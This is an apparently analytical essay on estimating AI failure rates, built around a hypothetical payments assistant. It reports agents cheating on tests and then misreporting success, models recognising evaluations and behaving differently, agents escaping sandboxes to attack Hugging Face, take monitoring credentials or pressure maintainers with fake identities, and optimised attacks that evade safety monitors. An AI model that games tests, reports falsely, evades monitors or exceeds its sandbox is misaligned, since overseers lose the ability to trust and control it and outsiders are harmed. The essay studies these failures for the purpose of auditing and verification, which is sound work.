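OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

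The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be due to chance. The gap between 0.8% and 4.1% is harder to interpret, because repeated runs of one scenario tend to give similar results, and 25 scenarios are a small sample of the tasks people give to agents. An average of 0.8% could come from a single scenario in which the agent cheats a fifth of the time, and a second such scenario among the 25 would double the average.

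The next results include a sample size, so their uncertainty is easier to calculate. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which each model tried to find a hidden piece of text within set rules. The institute counted any banned shortcut as cheating. The intervals below use the Clopper–Pearson method and assume that the 475 runs per model are independent.

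| Model | Runs with cheating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 11–18% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 10–16% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 9–15% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 7–12% |

The three OpenAI models are too close together to rank. If several runs used the same task, the true intervals are wider.

These rates measure a tendency under test conditions, which may not carry over to an accounts department. They are still relevant to whether an assistant misleads its user, because an agent that cheats and reports success has misrepresented its work. Asking the agent whether it cheated is unreliable. UK AISI found that models sometimes failed to admit to cheating when questioned, and that they described it as wrong in fewer than half of cases. Some may have misunderstood the rules. The auditors would have to check the payments assistant's answers against the bank's records themselves.

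## Experiments on whether test results carry over to use

The auditors of the payments assistant want to know how often it misleads the accounts staff, but they measure how often it gives misleading answers in tests. The estimate carries over only if the tests resemble real use. It can fail to carry over if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently, if attackers look for cases that the testers never tried, or if the questions, the tools or the model have changed since the test.

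### Test recognition

Test recognition means that a model notices or suspects it is being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one of the institute's pre-release tests, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reports that test recognition in Chinese models rose from almost none to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

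The 96% figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 concluded it was in a test or that its behaviour changed. A model can suspect a test without saying so, and a model that voices a suspicion may not act on it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives an example of a model suspecting a test long before saying so. In a simulated conversation spanning many months, an early version of the model advised a user who had become heavily dependent on it. It behaved well, declining to make major decisions for the user and suggesting a therapist. Nothing in the conversation mentioned a test, but a tool that translates the model's internal activity into words repeatedly described the conversation as a graded exercise. The model raised the possibility in its written reasoning only much later, and briefly. Testers who search only the written reasoning will therefore miss some cases in which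 a model recognizes a test.

The same analysis found cases in which the model internally treated its surroundings as fake but still took an unauthorised action, or complied with a request that it seemed to regard as a test of whether it would refuse. So recognising a test does not always lead to good behaviour. The researchers mostly examined transcripts that their monitoring had flagged as concerning, so these cases do not show how often this happens.

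Anthropic has also tried to measure how often recognizing a test affects what a model does. A judge model scores each transcript from an automated audit, and a high score means that the audited model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts got a high score, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But Anthropic gave little indication of whether this made those choices better or worse, or by how much.

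Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, where it used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). However, Mythos 5.2 said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic cautions that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

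Either better training or the model recognising tests could explain the fall from 39% to 3.1%. Suppose Mythos 5.2 still broke the rules in 39% of the scenarios it took for real, and never in those it recognised as tests. Recognising 92% of the scenarios would then be enough to bring its overall rate down to 3.1%. But Opus 5.5 had almost the same rate and voiced suspicion less often, which is some evidence that training explains the fall. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagreed about which explanation accounted for the better behaviour of models released after Mythos 5.

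### Changing whether a model expects a test

Comparing two models cannot show whether test results carry over to use, because training may change both their behaviour and their ability to recognise tests. A better experiment keeps the model fixed and changes only whether it classifies the situation as a test.

peralice ran a small experiment using a task that tempts models to cheat (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). Some runs began with an extra line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With this line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

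The result comes from a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. The extra line may also have worked as a hint that cheating would count against the model. But other observations in the same post suggest that good test results may not carry over. On a wider set of tempting tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. Yet Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring program, and peralice judged that it lies and overclaims about as much as Opus 5.5. Its false reports were so convincing that peralice at first thought the graders were flagging honest work.

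Researchers can also make a model less likely to recognize a test by suppressing the internal activity that represents being in one. When Anthropic did this to Claude Mythos Preview, the model behaved slightly worse. In the later Claude Opus 4.7, suppression increased deception by more than it had in earlier models. These results suggest that models behave better in some tests because they recognize that they are being tested. However, the suppression can also disturb other parts of a model's computation, so reduced recognition may not account for the whole change.

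OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching, according to 凤凰网.

Models can also mistake real situations for tests. During a UK AISI evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the evaluation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results.

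A model's remark that a scenario is fake may therefore be an excuse for an action rather than the cause of it. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat misbehaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning includes the claim that the setting is a simulation.

### How recognition weakens a clean record

Suppose the payments assistant misbehaves only when it does not recognise a test, and it recognises 96% of tests. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the usual formula gives an upper bound of about 0.1% at 95% confidence. But the assistant would have behaved well in 2,880 of those tests whatever its failure rate elsewhere. Only the other 120 are informative, and they give a bound of

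1 − 0.05^(1/120) ≈ 2.5%

on its failure rate in unrecognised cases. The auditors would need 75,000 clean tests to bring this back to 0.1%.

| Share of tests recognised | Informative tests out of 3,000 | Upper bound in unrecognised cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 1,500 | 0.2% |
| 96% | 120 | 2.5% |
| 99% | 30 | 9.5% |
| 99.9% | 3 | 63% |

This is a worst-case assumption, not a finding about any model. Fable 5.2 still cheated in 7% of runs after reading that it was in a benchmark, so it does not always behave perfectly when it has reason to expect a test.

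The calculation also shows why testers need to know how often a model suspects it is being tested during ordinary use. If the assistant suspected a test in 96% of real cases too, it could misbehave in at most 2.5% of the remaining 4%, which is 0.1% of all cases, so the original bound would still hold. The bound could fail if the model can tell real use from tests and therefore suspects a test less often in real use.

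The bound is even weaker if the assistant recognises some tests without saying so. If the auditors find 120 tests in which the assistant voiced no suspicion, but it recognised half of them as tests, only 60 are informative and the bound rises to 4.9%.

A model could also evade tests without recognising them, by misbehaving so rarely that a few thousand tests would probably miss it. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 can do this by instructing it to take a harmless action 1% of the time. When the prompt supplied a source of randomness or a procedure for making random choices, the model took the action, though less often than instructed. When it had to find its own randomness, it never took the action in 4,000 samples. This second result is reassuring about this strategy, at least for this model and the prompts Anthropic tried.

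### Attackers who adapt

If a model recognises that it is being tested, the results can be misleading even if nobody intends it. Attackers deliberately make test results misleading by studying a defence and looking for what it misses.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

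Test results for monitors can also fail to carry over. *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) describes a UK AISI study in which a monitor built on GPT-5.4 missed at most 0.5% of successful harmful actions in standard tests, but up to 23% when the researchers optimised the attacks.

A low success rate over a fixed set of attacks cannot rule this out. Suppose the auditors try 1,000 recorded attacks on the payments assistant and all of them fail. At 95% confidence, at most about 0.3% of attacks from the same source would succeed. This bound does not apply to a new attacker, whose attacks are not a random sample from that source. Even if they were, the attacker could keep trying. With a 0.3% chance of success per independent attempt, 1,000 attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one success. A skilled attacker who learns from each failure may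 need far fewer attempts, and can then reuse whatever worked.

Testers can search for stronger attacks themselves. In one evaluation, Anthropic instructed Mythos 5.1 to complete a harmful side task on a Linux machine without alerting a monitor, and ran an automated search for the instructions that produced the most undetected successes. With the best instructions found, the model succeeded undetected in about 22% of attempts without extended reasoning and 13% with it. Much of this success was due to the search. This rate is more informative than one measured on a fixed set of attacks, but it is not an upper limit on what an attacker can achieve, because a better search might find instructions that succeed more often.

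Another approach is to measure how much effort an attack takes. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government announcement from 2025, states that the institute could bypass the safeguards of every system it tested. But the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of request, rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models. This is progress, but others may be able to copy a jailbreak in seconds once it has been found, and the time needed to find one depends on the experts' skill.

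### Ordinary change

Test results can stop applying even when nobody is attacking and the model does not recognise tests. Suppose 99% of the questions staff ask an assistant are routine, and it misleads them in 0.05% of its answers to those questions. The other 1% are about disputes with suppliers, and there the rate is 5%. The overall rate is about 0.1%. If trouble with a new supplier raises disputes to 10% of questions, the overall rate becomes about 0.5%, although the assistant has not changed. Auditors who recorded a rate for each kind of question can recalculate the overall rate, but not for kinds of question that their tests left out.

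Even tests of the same broad property can disagree. In Anthropic's automated audit, which ran about 4,100 investigations per model, Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more honest than earlier models and less likely to claim falsely that it had finished a task. But on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, Mythos 5.1 was less honest than other recent Claude models. It was more willing to write claims it recognised as false, for example that the moon landing was faked, when the developer instructed it to and it judged the harm to be low. Which result matters more for the payments assistant depends on the instructions its owner gives it.

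The software around a model can change its behaviour as well. Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions that Anthropic uses in its chat service than without them, so a company that writes its own instructions may get different results. Anthropic's released models also come with classifiers that can interrupt a conversation, and in Fable 5.1 another model may then take over. When Anthropic tested the whole system, these switches made several scores slightly worse, which a test of one model alone would not have shown.

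A new version of a model can improve in some respects and get worse in others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, in multi-turn conversations, the model did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on tracking and surveillance. After an update, an assistant's owner therefore cannot assume that the old failure rate is still an upper limit. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges as a limitation of its own assessment that models' tendencies may change suddenly with scale.

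Longer tasks also give the assistant more chances to fail, just as a safety guarantee for each turn implies a weaker one for the whole conversation. If the assistant has a 0.1% chance of failing at each step, it has about an 18% chance of failing at least once in 200 independent steps.

### Making tests more like use

One remedy is to base tests on real use. RealityTest, released by UK AISI in June 2026, measures whether AI systems disclose what they are, using questions based on how real users ask. It covers five languages, in text and speech. The owner of the payments assistant could test a new version on last month's questions before installing it.

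Replaying works best for single questions. In a longer conversation, the new version may answer differently from the old one, and the user's recorded reply may no longer make sense. Tools cause a similar problem, because a test usually cannot send real payments and has to simulate the bank's response. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) notes that inconsistent data or tool responses can reveal to the model that it is being tested.

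Developers can also keep measuring once people are using the model. OpenAI monitors its models during training and internal use, and runs auditing agents to look for misbehaviour. Anthropic's internal monitoring found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers and broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Such cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, so a few thousand tests might well have missed them. Monitoring real use avoids the question of whether tests resemble real use, but it counts only what the monitor detects, and the monitor may detect a harmful action too late to prevent it.

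The most ambitious remedy is a test that the model cannot distinguish from use. Suppose a detector sees everything the model sees, including the responses of its tools, and answers "test" or "use". Let d be the largest possible difference, for any detector, between how often it answers "test" in tests and how often it does so in use. If failure depends only on what the model sees and does, then

failure rate in use ≤ failure rate in tests + d.

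This holds even for a model that tries to behave well only in tests, because it can't tell tests from use any better than the best detector can. But the bound is useful only if d is very small. If the best detector is right 51% of the time when tests and real cases are equally common, d is 2%, so a 0.1% bound from tests becomes a 2.1% bound in use.

For the payments assistant, the auditors could put test invoices into the ordinary queue and have the monitor stop the resulting payments before they reach the bank. They could then train a detector to tell the test invoices from the real ones. If the detector succeeds, d is large and the tests need improvement. If it fails, d could still be large, because a better detector might succeed.

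## What incidents and operating records show

Investigators can use records of systems in use to check both proofs and estimates. When a system fails despite a safety proof, they can look for the false assumption in the proof. They can also compare an estimated failure rate with the system's later record to see whether the estimate still holds.

### Bugs in verified software

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, searched for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. Each system keeps copies of the same data on several servers so the service can survive a crash. The servers follow a protocol, a set of rules for keeping the copies consistent. Such protocols are notoriously hard to implement correctly.

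The researchers spent more than eight months looking for errors in the protocols and found none. They found 16 bugs elsewhere.

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 | Verdi erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data. |
| Verification tools | 3 | In some circumstances, IronFleet's tools could accept an incorrect program. |
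| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request only once. |

These parts typically come to a few hundred lines, a tiny fraction of the trusted base. IronFleet had the least unverified code and no bugs in its connecting code.

One of the 11 bugs involved a function that Verdi's tools had generated from proved code. When one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of memory and crashed another server. The proof did not model this kind of memory. The crash did not contradict the theorem, because the theorem ruled out wrong answers and a crashed server gives no answer.

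Networks sometimes deliver a message twice. IronFleet's code ignored duplicates, but its specification did not require this, so the program still passed verification after the researchers disabled the feature by changing seven lines. The developers replied that they knew of the omission and did not consider the feature part of the property they had set out to prove. If the link between the payments assistant's monitor and the bank had the same gap, the monitor could count a payment once while the bank paid it twice.

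Fonseca and colleagues turned this experiment into a general test of specifications, in which a tool deliberately breaks the code and checks whether the proof fails. The owner of the payment monitor could delete the condition v > 0 and run the proof again. If the proof still succeeded, the specification would be incomplete. The researchers also built tests for the connecting code and the tools, and their full toolkit detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

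Three prototypes are a small sample, and the researchers may have missed bugs, especially in the underlying operating systems. But when they reviewed known bugs in mature unverified systems, they found many protocol errors. Together with seL4's record, this is good evidence that proofs remove the errors they cover.

Many projects prove or check only a design and then write the code separately. *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (2024) examines ZooKeeper, a system that helps groups of servers coordinate. Its protocol treats one action as a single step, but the code performs it as several operations that can overlap with others. Checking the protocol cannot reveal errors caused by this overlap. The payment monitor would have the same problem if its proof assumed one request at a time but its code handled two at once. The paper reports similar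 gaps in other projects, including the databases MongoDB and TiDB.

Antithesis, which sells software testing, found bugs in several implementations of Raft, the protocol that Verdi's developers verified. The company still recommends starting from a formal specification, because it expects far more bugs without one.

### Hardware outside the model

Proofs about software usually describe a processor by the official effect of each instruction, but instructions on real processors have other effects. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two families of attack that exploit a common time-saving technique in which a processor predicts which instructions will come next and starts on them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the work can leave traces in the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. Another program can sometimes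 infer a secret from these traces by timing its own operations.

This is a side channel, a route by which information escapes through a physical effect such as time or power consumption. In a model that leaves out the cache and the clock, the discarded work has no effect, so a proof of secrecy in that model can be correct while the real machine leaks. The payment limit does not itself depend on secrecy, but if the leaked secret is the monitor's password for the bank, the assistant can bypass the monitor.

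Hardware can also change data that no instruction has written to. In 2014, Kim and colleagues showed that repeatedly accessing one row of a memory chip can flip bits in neighbouring rows. They produced such errors in 110 of the 129 modules they tested. A flipped bit in the monitor's counter could lower the recorded total and allow more payments. The proof would still be valid for a machine whose memory works as described.

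### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation that launched tens of thousands of agents. It relied on controls to keep the agents off the open internet and apart from one another, but both kinds of isolation failed.

METR (2026), an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that took part in the investigation, counted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

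On 19 July, according to Axios, agents identified a recently disclosed weakness in a machine underlying their test environment. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Anderson's second requirement for a reference monitor is that the program it controls cannot tamper with it, and access to such credentials puts that in doubt.

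OpenAI's engineers believed that the sandbox was secure but had not proved it. To prove isolation, they would have had to list every permitted connection and show that nothing an agent did could open another. The break-in shows how unreliable confidence in a sandbox can be without a proof, but it is not evidence that a proof can fail.

A small-scale test might not have given warning. Suppose each agent has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. A trial with 1,000 agents would have a 90% chance of no escapes, but with 20,000 agents the chance of at least one is 86%. This assumes that the agents act independently. If they can share messages, one agent's discovery may let hundreds escape.

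CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that the behaviour had emerged in its research environment more than two months before the intrusion. OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes most of the activity to a research prototype that the company never intended to release, so failure rates measured on its released models would not have applied to that prototype.

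Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI still had not disclosed everything about the break-in when the reports came out in August.

### A sandbox that held

In the same month, agents in a UK AISI evaluation attacked real people. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that no agent escaped from the sandbox. The institute had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and it had switched off the developers' misuse filters. The sandbox separated the agents from the institute's other systems, which they did not attack, but it was not designed to protect the public.

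In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and used fake identities to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused to approve it. The institute found no evidence of resulting harm but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided.

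The staff had assumed that models with alignment training did not need explicit instructions to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty task prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the intended scope. The faulty prompt does not fully explain the behaviour, since some agents with correct instructions acted the same way.

Nine of the ten runs used Mythos 5, which was used in 43 runs overall, a rate of about 21%. The tenth was one of 35 runs that used GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are weak evidence of how often either model would do this elsewhere. Some agents reused accounts and instructions that earlier agents had left online, so the runs were not independent and the usual confidence intervals would be too narrow.

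The activity began on 25 July, and the institute's general security monitoring detected it on 28 July. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the monitoring could detect actions only after they had happened. The institute paused its riskiest evaluations, and by October it had restricted internet access and begun monitoring evaluations as they ran (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

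An experiment UK AISI published in April 2026 had already shown how hard it is to list every path into or out of a sandbox. Despite countermeasures, a sandboxed agent worked out the institute's name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of the institute's research history.

### A hardened test network

UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network for testing how well models can attack such networks. Unlike earlier test networks, it contained no deliberate weakness for the model to find, and it followed many recommended security practices. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected it to hold much longer than it did.

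Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra took control in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. If the runs are independent, this result implies with 95% confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds at least 78% of the time under these conditions. The median successful run cost $168.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. If AISI had tested only that model, it would have recorded no successful attacks on the network. That record would have been accurate, but it would have reflected the attacker's skill as much as the network's security.

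The conditions favoured the models in several ways. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the institute's caveats:

- The institute had disabled the models' safeguards.
- Neither people nor AI systems responded to the attack while it was under way.
- One of the usual Windows protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation.
- A mistake in a router's settings gave the models a better starting position than the designers intended.

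The last item makes it hard to judge how secure the intended design was, because the network the institute tested did not match it. The network was also small and had no real users or cloud services, so the results do not give a success rate against real companies. They do show that following good practice and passing an expert review are not enough to certify a network.

### Which failures a proof could prevent

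The incidents involve four kinds of failure, and a proof would have helped with some more than others.

| Failure | Examples | Could a proof have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong specification | IronFleet's specification allowed repeated requests. UK AISI's sandbox protected the institute but not the public. | No. The system could meet the specification and still do harm. |
| False assumption | Verdi's developers expected disk operations to survive crashes intact. Models of processors left out the cache. | Only if the proof also covered the disk or the cache. |
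| Unchecked path | OpenAI's agents found ways to reach one another and the internet. | Yes, if the proof covered every connection. |
| Misconfiguration | Zero Energy's router had the wrong settings. | Yes, if the proof covered the settings in use. |

The categories overlap, because an unchecked path also violates the assumption that no such path exists. The owner of the payments assistant can use the table to decide what to test after the proof is finished. Testers could send the same request twice, restart the monitor during a payment, and try to reach the bank without going through the monitor. A correct proof about the monitor's code would not reveal a failure in any of these tests.

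### Road deaths and the miles needed to measure them

Driverless cars have the longest public record of any AI system whose failures can kill. Kalra and Paddock (2016), two researchers at the RAND Corporation, calculated in *Driving to Safety* how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive

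ln(20) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. This is the problem that Butler and Finelli described for aircraft, though the permitted failure rate for cars is much less strict.

It takes more driving to draw conclusions from a record that includes deaths. The fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles to measure a death rate of this size to within 20%. If the fleet really is 20% safer than human drivers, it would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing it.

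Suppose a company's driverless taxis have driven 270 million miles, about the distance in the first calculation, and have been in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

Injuries are common enough for this distance to be informative. Kalra and Paddock put the US average at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, which would mean about 208 over 270 million. An 82% drop from a number that large is far too big to be chance. The comparison could still be biased, since it depends on how well the human drivers match the cars' roads and hours, and on how many minor injuries people fail to report. The risk is greater if the company does the analysis itself.

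The same distance provides much weaker evidence about deaths. At the average human rate, about three people would die in 270 million miles. Even with no deaths, the upper bound would be 1.11 per 100 million miles, slightly above the human average. One death would raise the bound to 1.76. Analysts also have to decide how to count a fatal crash that another driver caused, and with so few cases each decision can change the conclusion.

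The cars may have reduced deaths as much as injuries, but the injury figures cannot establish this, because deaths may come from different kinds of crash. If the death rate were 80% below the human average, the company could show an improvement after 600 million miles rather than billions. Two or fewer deaths over that distance would show with 95% confidence that the cars are safer than the average human driver, and at that death rate the cars would have about an 85% chance of staying within that limit.

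### New conditions on the freeway

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless taxis from freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. It continued to provide more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

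According to Waymo, the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would add nothing to the injury-crash rate, even though the cars had done something dangerous. The average rate can also be low even if the cars fail often in rare conditions. If one mile in 100,000 passed a freeway closure, a record of 270 million miles would contain only about 2,700 such miles, and the cars could mishandle all of them with little effect on the overall rate.

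A monitor could enforce the safety property "never enter a closed road" if it had a complete and current list of closures. Without one, it would have to rely on a vision system to recognise cones, signs and patrol cars, and someone would have to estimate that system's error rate.

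## Proposals to prove a whole system safe against a model of the world

A monitor that keeps taxis off closed roads needs a list of closures, which is a very small model of the world. Some researchers want to build much larger models and prove that, according to those models, an AI system's actions will rarely cause harm. If this worked, it might cover the fifth thing the owner wants of the payments assistant, that its payments serve the user's real interests. That depends on what happens after a payment, such as whether the goods arrive and what else the company turns out to need the money for.

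Dalrymple and colleagues call this approach guaranteed safe AI. It has three components:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable, using the quantities in the world model.
- The verifier shows how far the system meets the specification, and produces a certificate that others can check.

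A proof about a network's weights relates its inputs to its outputs, and adding a world model lets a proof also relate those outputs to outcomes, such as a company losing money to a dishonest supplier.

### How a certificate comes about

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, a plan for a British research programme, gives a sample specification. In words, it is

Pr(someone comes to harm who would not have if the AI had done nothing) < 10⁻⁴.

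The comparison with doing nothing leaves out harm that would have happened anyway. It also lets an assistant that never pays anyone meet the specification perfectly, so developers need a second specification for doing the task well.

The certificate would cover every starting condition C in a stated set I:

Pr(harm | C) ≤ p for every C in I.

This is a certified claim about a probability, because the proof derives the bound p from the probabilities in the world model, without sampling any runs. Unless p is zero, harm can still happen while the certificate holds. If 10,000 companies each used an assistant with a harm probability of exactly 10⁻⁴, harm would occur at one of them on average.

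Dalrymple proposes to produce such certificates roughly as follows:

1. Experts and AI systems write the world model and the specification in a formal language, and people review every change.
2. Developers train an AI system to do the task and to be easy to verify. If the verifier finds a situation in which the system breaks the specification, they add it to the training data.
3. Another AI system searches for a proof that the trained system meets the specification.
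4. A small, verified program checks the proof. If it accepts, and the people responsible accept the remaining risk, the system goes into use.
5. A monitor then compares incoming data with the world model and looks for signs that the model is wrong.

### A barrier function

The third and fourth steps rely on certificates that are hard to find but easy to check, commonly barrier functions. Suppose a driverless car is moving at v metres per second towards a stationary obstacle d metres ahead, and its brakes can slow it by at least a metres per second every second. We want to prove that the car never hits the obstacle.

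The condition d > 0 holds at the start, but it is not an invariant. A car one metre from the obstacle at 20 metres per second satisfies it and still crashes. A better choice is

B = v² − 2ad.

The car brakes fully whenever B reaches zero. If the brakes slow the car at exactly the rate a, then v² and 2ad both fall at the rate 2av, so B stays the same. If they slow it faster, B falls. A car that starts with B ≤ 0 therefore keeps B ≤ 0. It cannot crash, because a crash would mean d = 0 with v above zero, which would make B positive.

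Finding the formula for B takes thought, but anyone can check it in two lines. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's 2026 revision of Dalrymple's plan, proposes letting AI systems search for certificates like B and trusting only the checker. If the controller is a neural network, the checker also has to bound the network's outputs.

In the version for systems with random elements, B must never be negative, must be at least 1 in every unsafe state, and must not rise on average at any step. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most the starting value of B. A starting value of 10⁻⁴ would prove the bound in Dalrymple's sample specification.

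The proof that the car is safe holds only relative to its world model. With a = 5, a car moving at 20 metres per second starts braking 40 metres from the obstacle and stops in time. On ice, the brakes might deliver only a = 2, and the car would hit the obstacle at about 15.5 metres per second, or 56 kilometres an hour. This could happen even if the proof contained no mistake, because its world model left out ice.

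### Degrees of rigour

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table shows some of their levels.

| World model (levels 0–5) | Safety specification (levels 0–7) | Verifier (levels 0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1: a trained simulator whose workings are opaque | 1: a pool of human judges | 1: ad hoc tests |
| 3: probabilistic models of cause and effect, fully audited by experts | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
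| 4: models proved to be sound simplifications of physics | 6: hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | 9: a sound bound on the probability of failure |
| 5: no model, because the property holds in every possible world | 7: everything people might want, in every context | 10: such a bound, with a proof short enough for people to read |

The payment limit needs only a Level 3 specification. "Serves the user's real interests" is close to Level 7, at least for one user.

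The researchers want a verifier at Level 8 or above for strong guarantees. But their definition of guaranteed safe AI also allows an estimated upper bound that approaches the right value as computation increases, for cases where nobody can find a proof or formally define the harm. That estimate may be too low at any given moment, so it is not a certificate in the sense used here.

One system can combine a strict model of its sensors with a looser model of the people around it. The world model can list everything a person might do instead of predicting what they will do, and the verifier must then prove that the specification holds for each possibility. This makes the proof more trustworthy but the specification harder to meet. For example, if the model allows a supplier to do anything, the supplier might take a company's money and send nothing. The verifier could then approve payment on delivery,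 but never payment in advance.

### When the world model may be wrong

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the system meets its specification for n steps in the model, the system meets it in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε at one in 10,000 and 1,000 steps, this is about 90%. Even if harm were proved impossible in the model, there could still be a 10% chance of harm in the world. To get that down to 10⁻⁴, ε would have to be about one in ten million. Establishing this would require comparing the model's predictions with what happens. By the rule for clean test records, 95% confidence would take about 30 million steps without an error, and the conditions would have to stay the same. The bound on harm in the world is therefore an estimate, even though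 the bound for the model is certified.

A system could also keep several world models and weigh each by how well it explains the data. Suppose the assistant is about to pay a supplier whose account number has just changed:

| World model | Weight | Predicted chance of fraud |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier changed banks | 90% | 0.01% |
| The records contain a mistake | 9% | 1% |
| Someone has taken over the supplier's email | 1% | 50% |

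The weighted average is about 0.6%, which might seem acceptable. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and co-authors proposed a more cautious rule, which uses the prediction of the model with the largest product of weight and predicted harm. Here that is the third model, which gives a 50% chance of fraud, so the assistant should not pay until someone has checked.

Let the selected model have weight w and predicted harm h, and let the true model have weight w* and predicted harm h*. The selection rule ensures that wh ≥ w*h*. If the true model has at least as much weight as the selected one, then h ≥ h*, so h is an upper bound on the harm the true model predicts.

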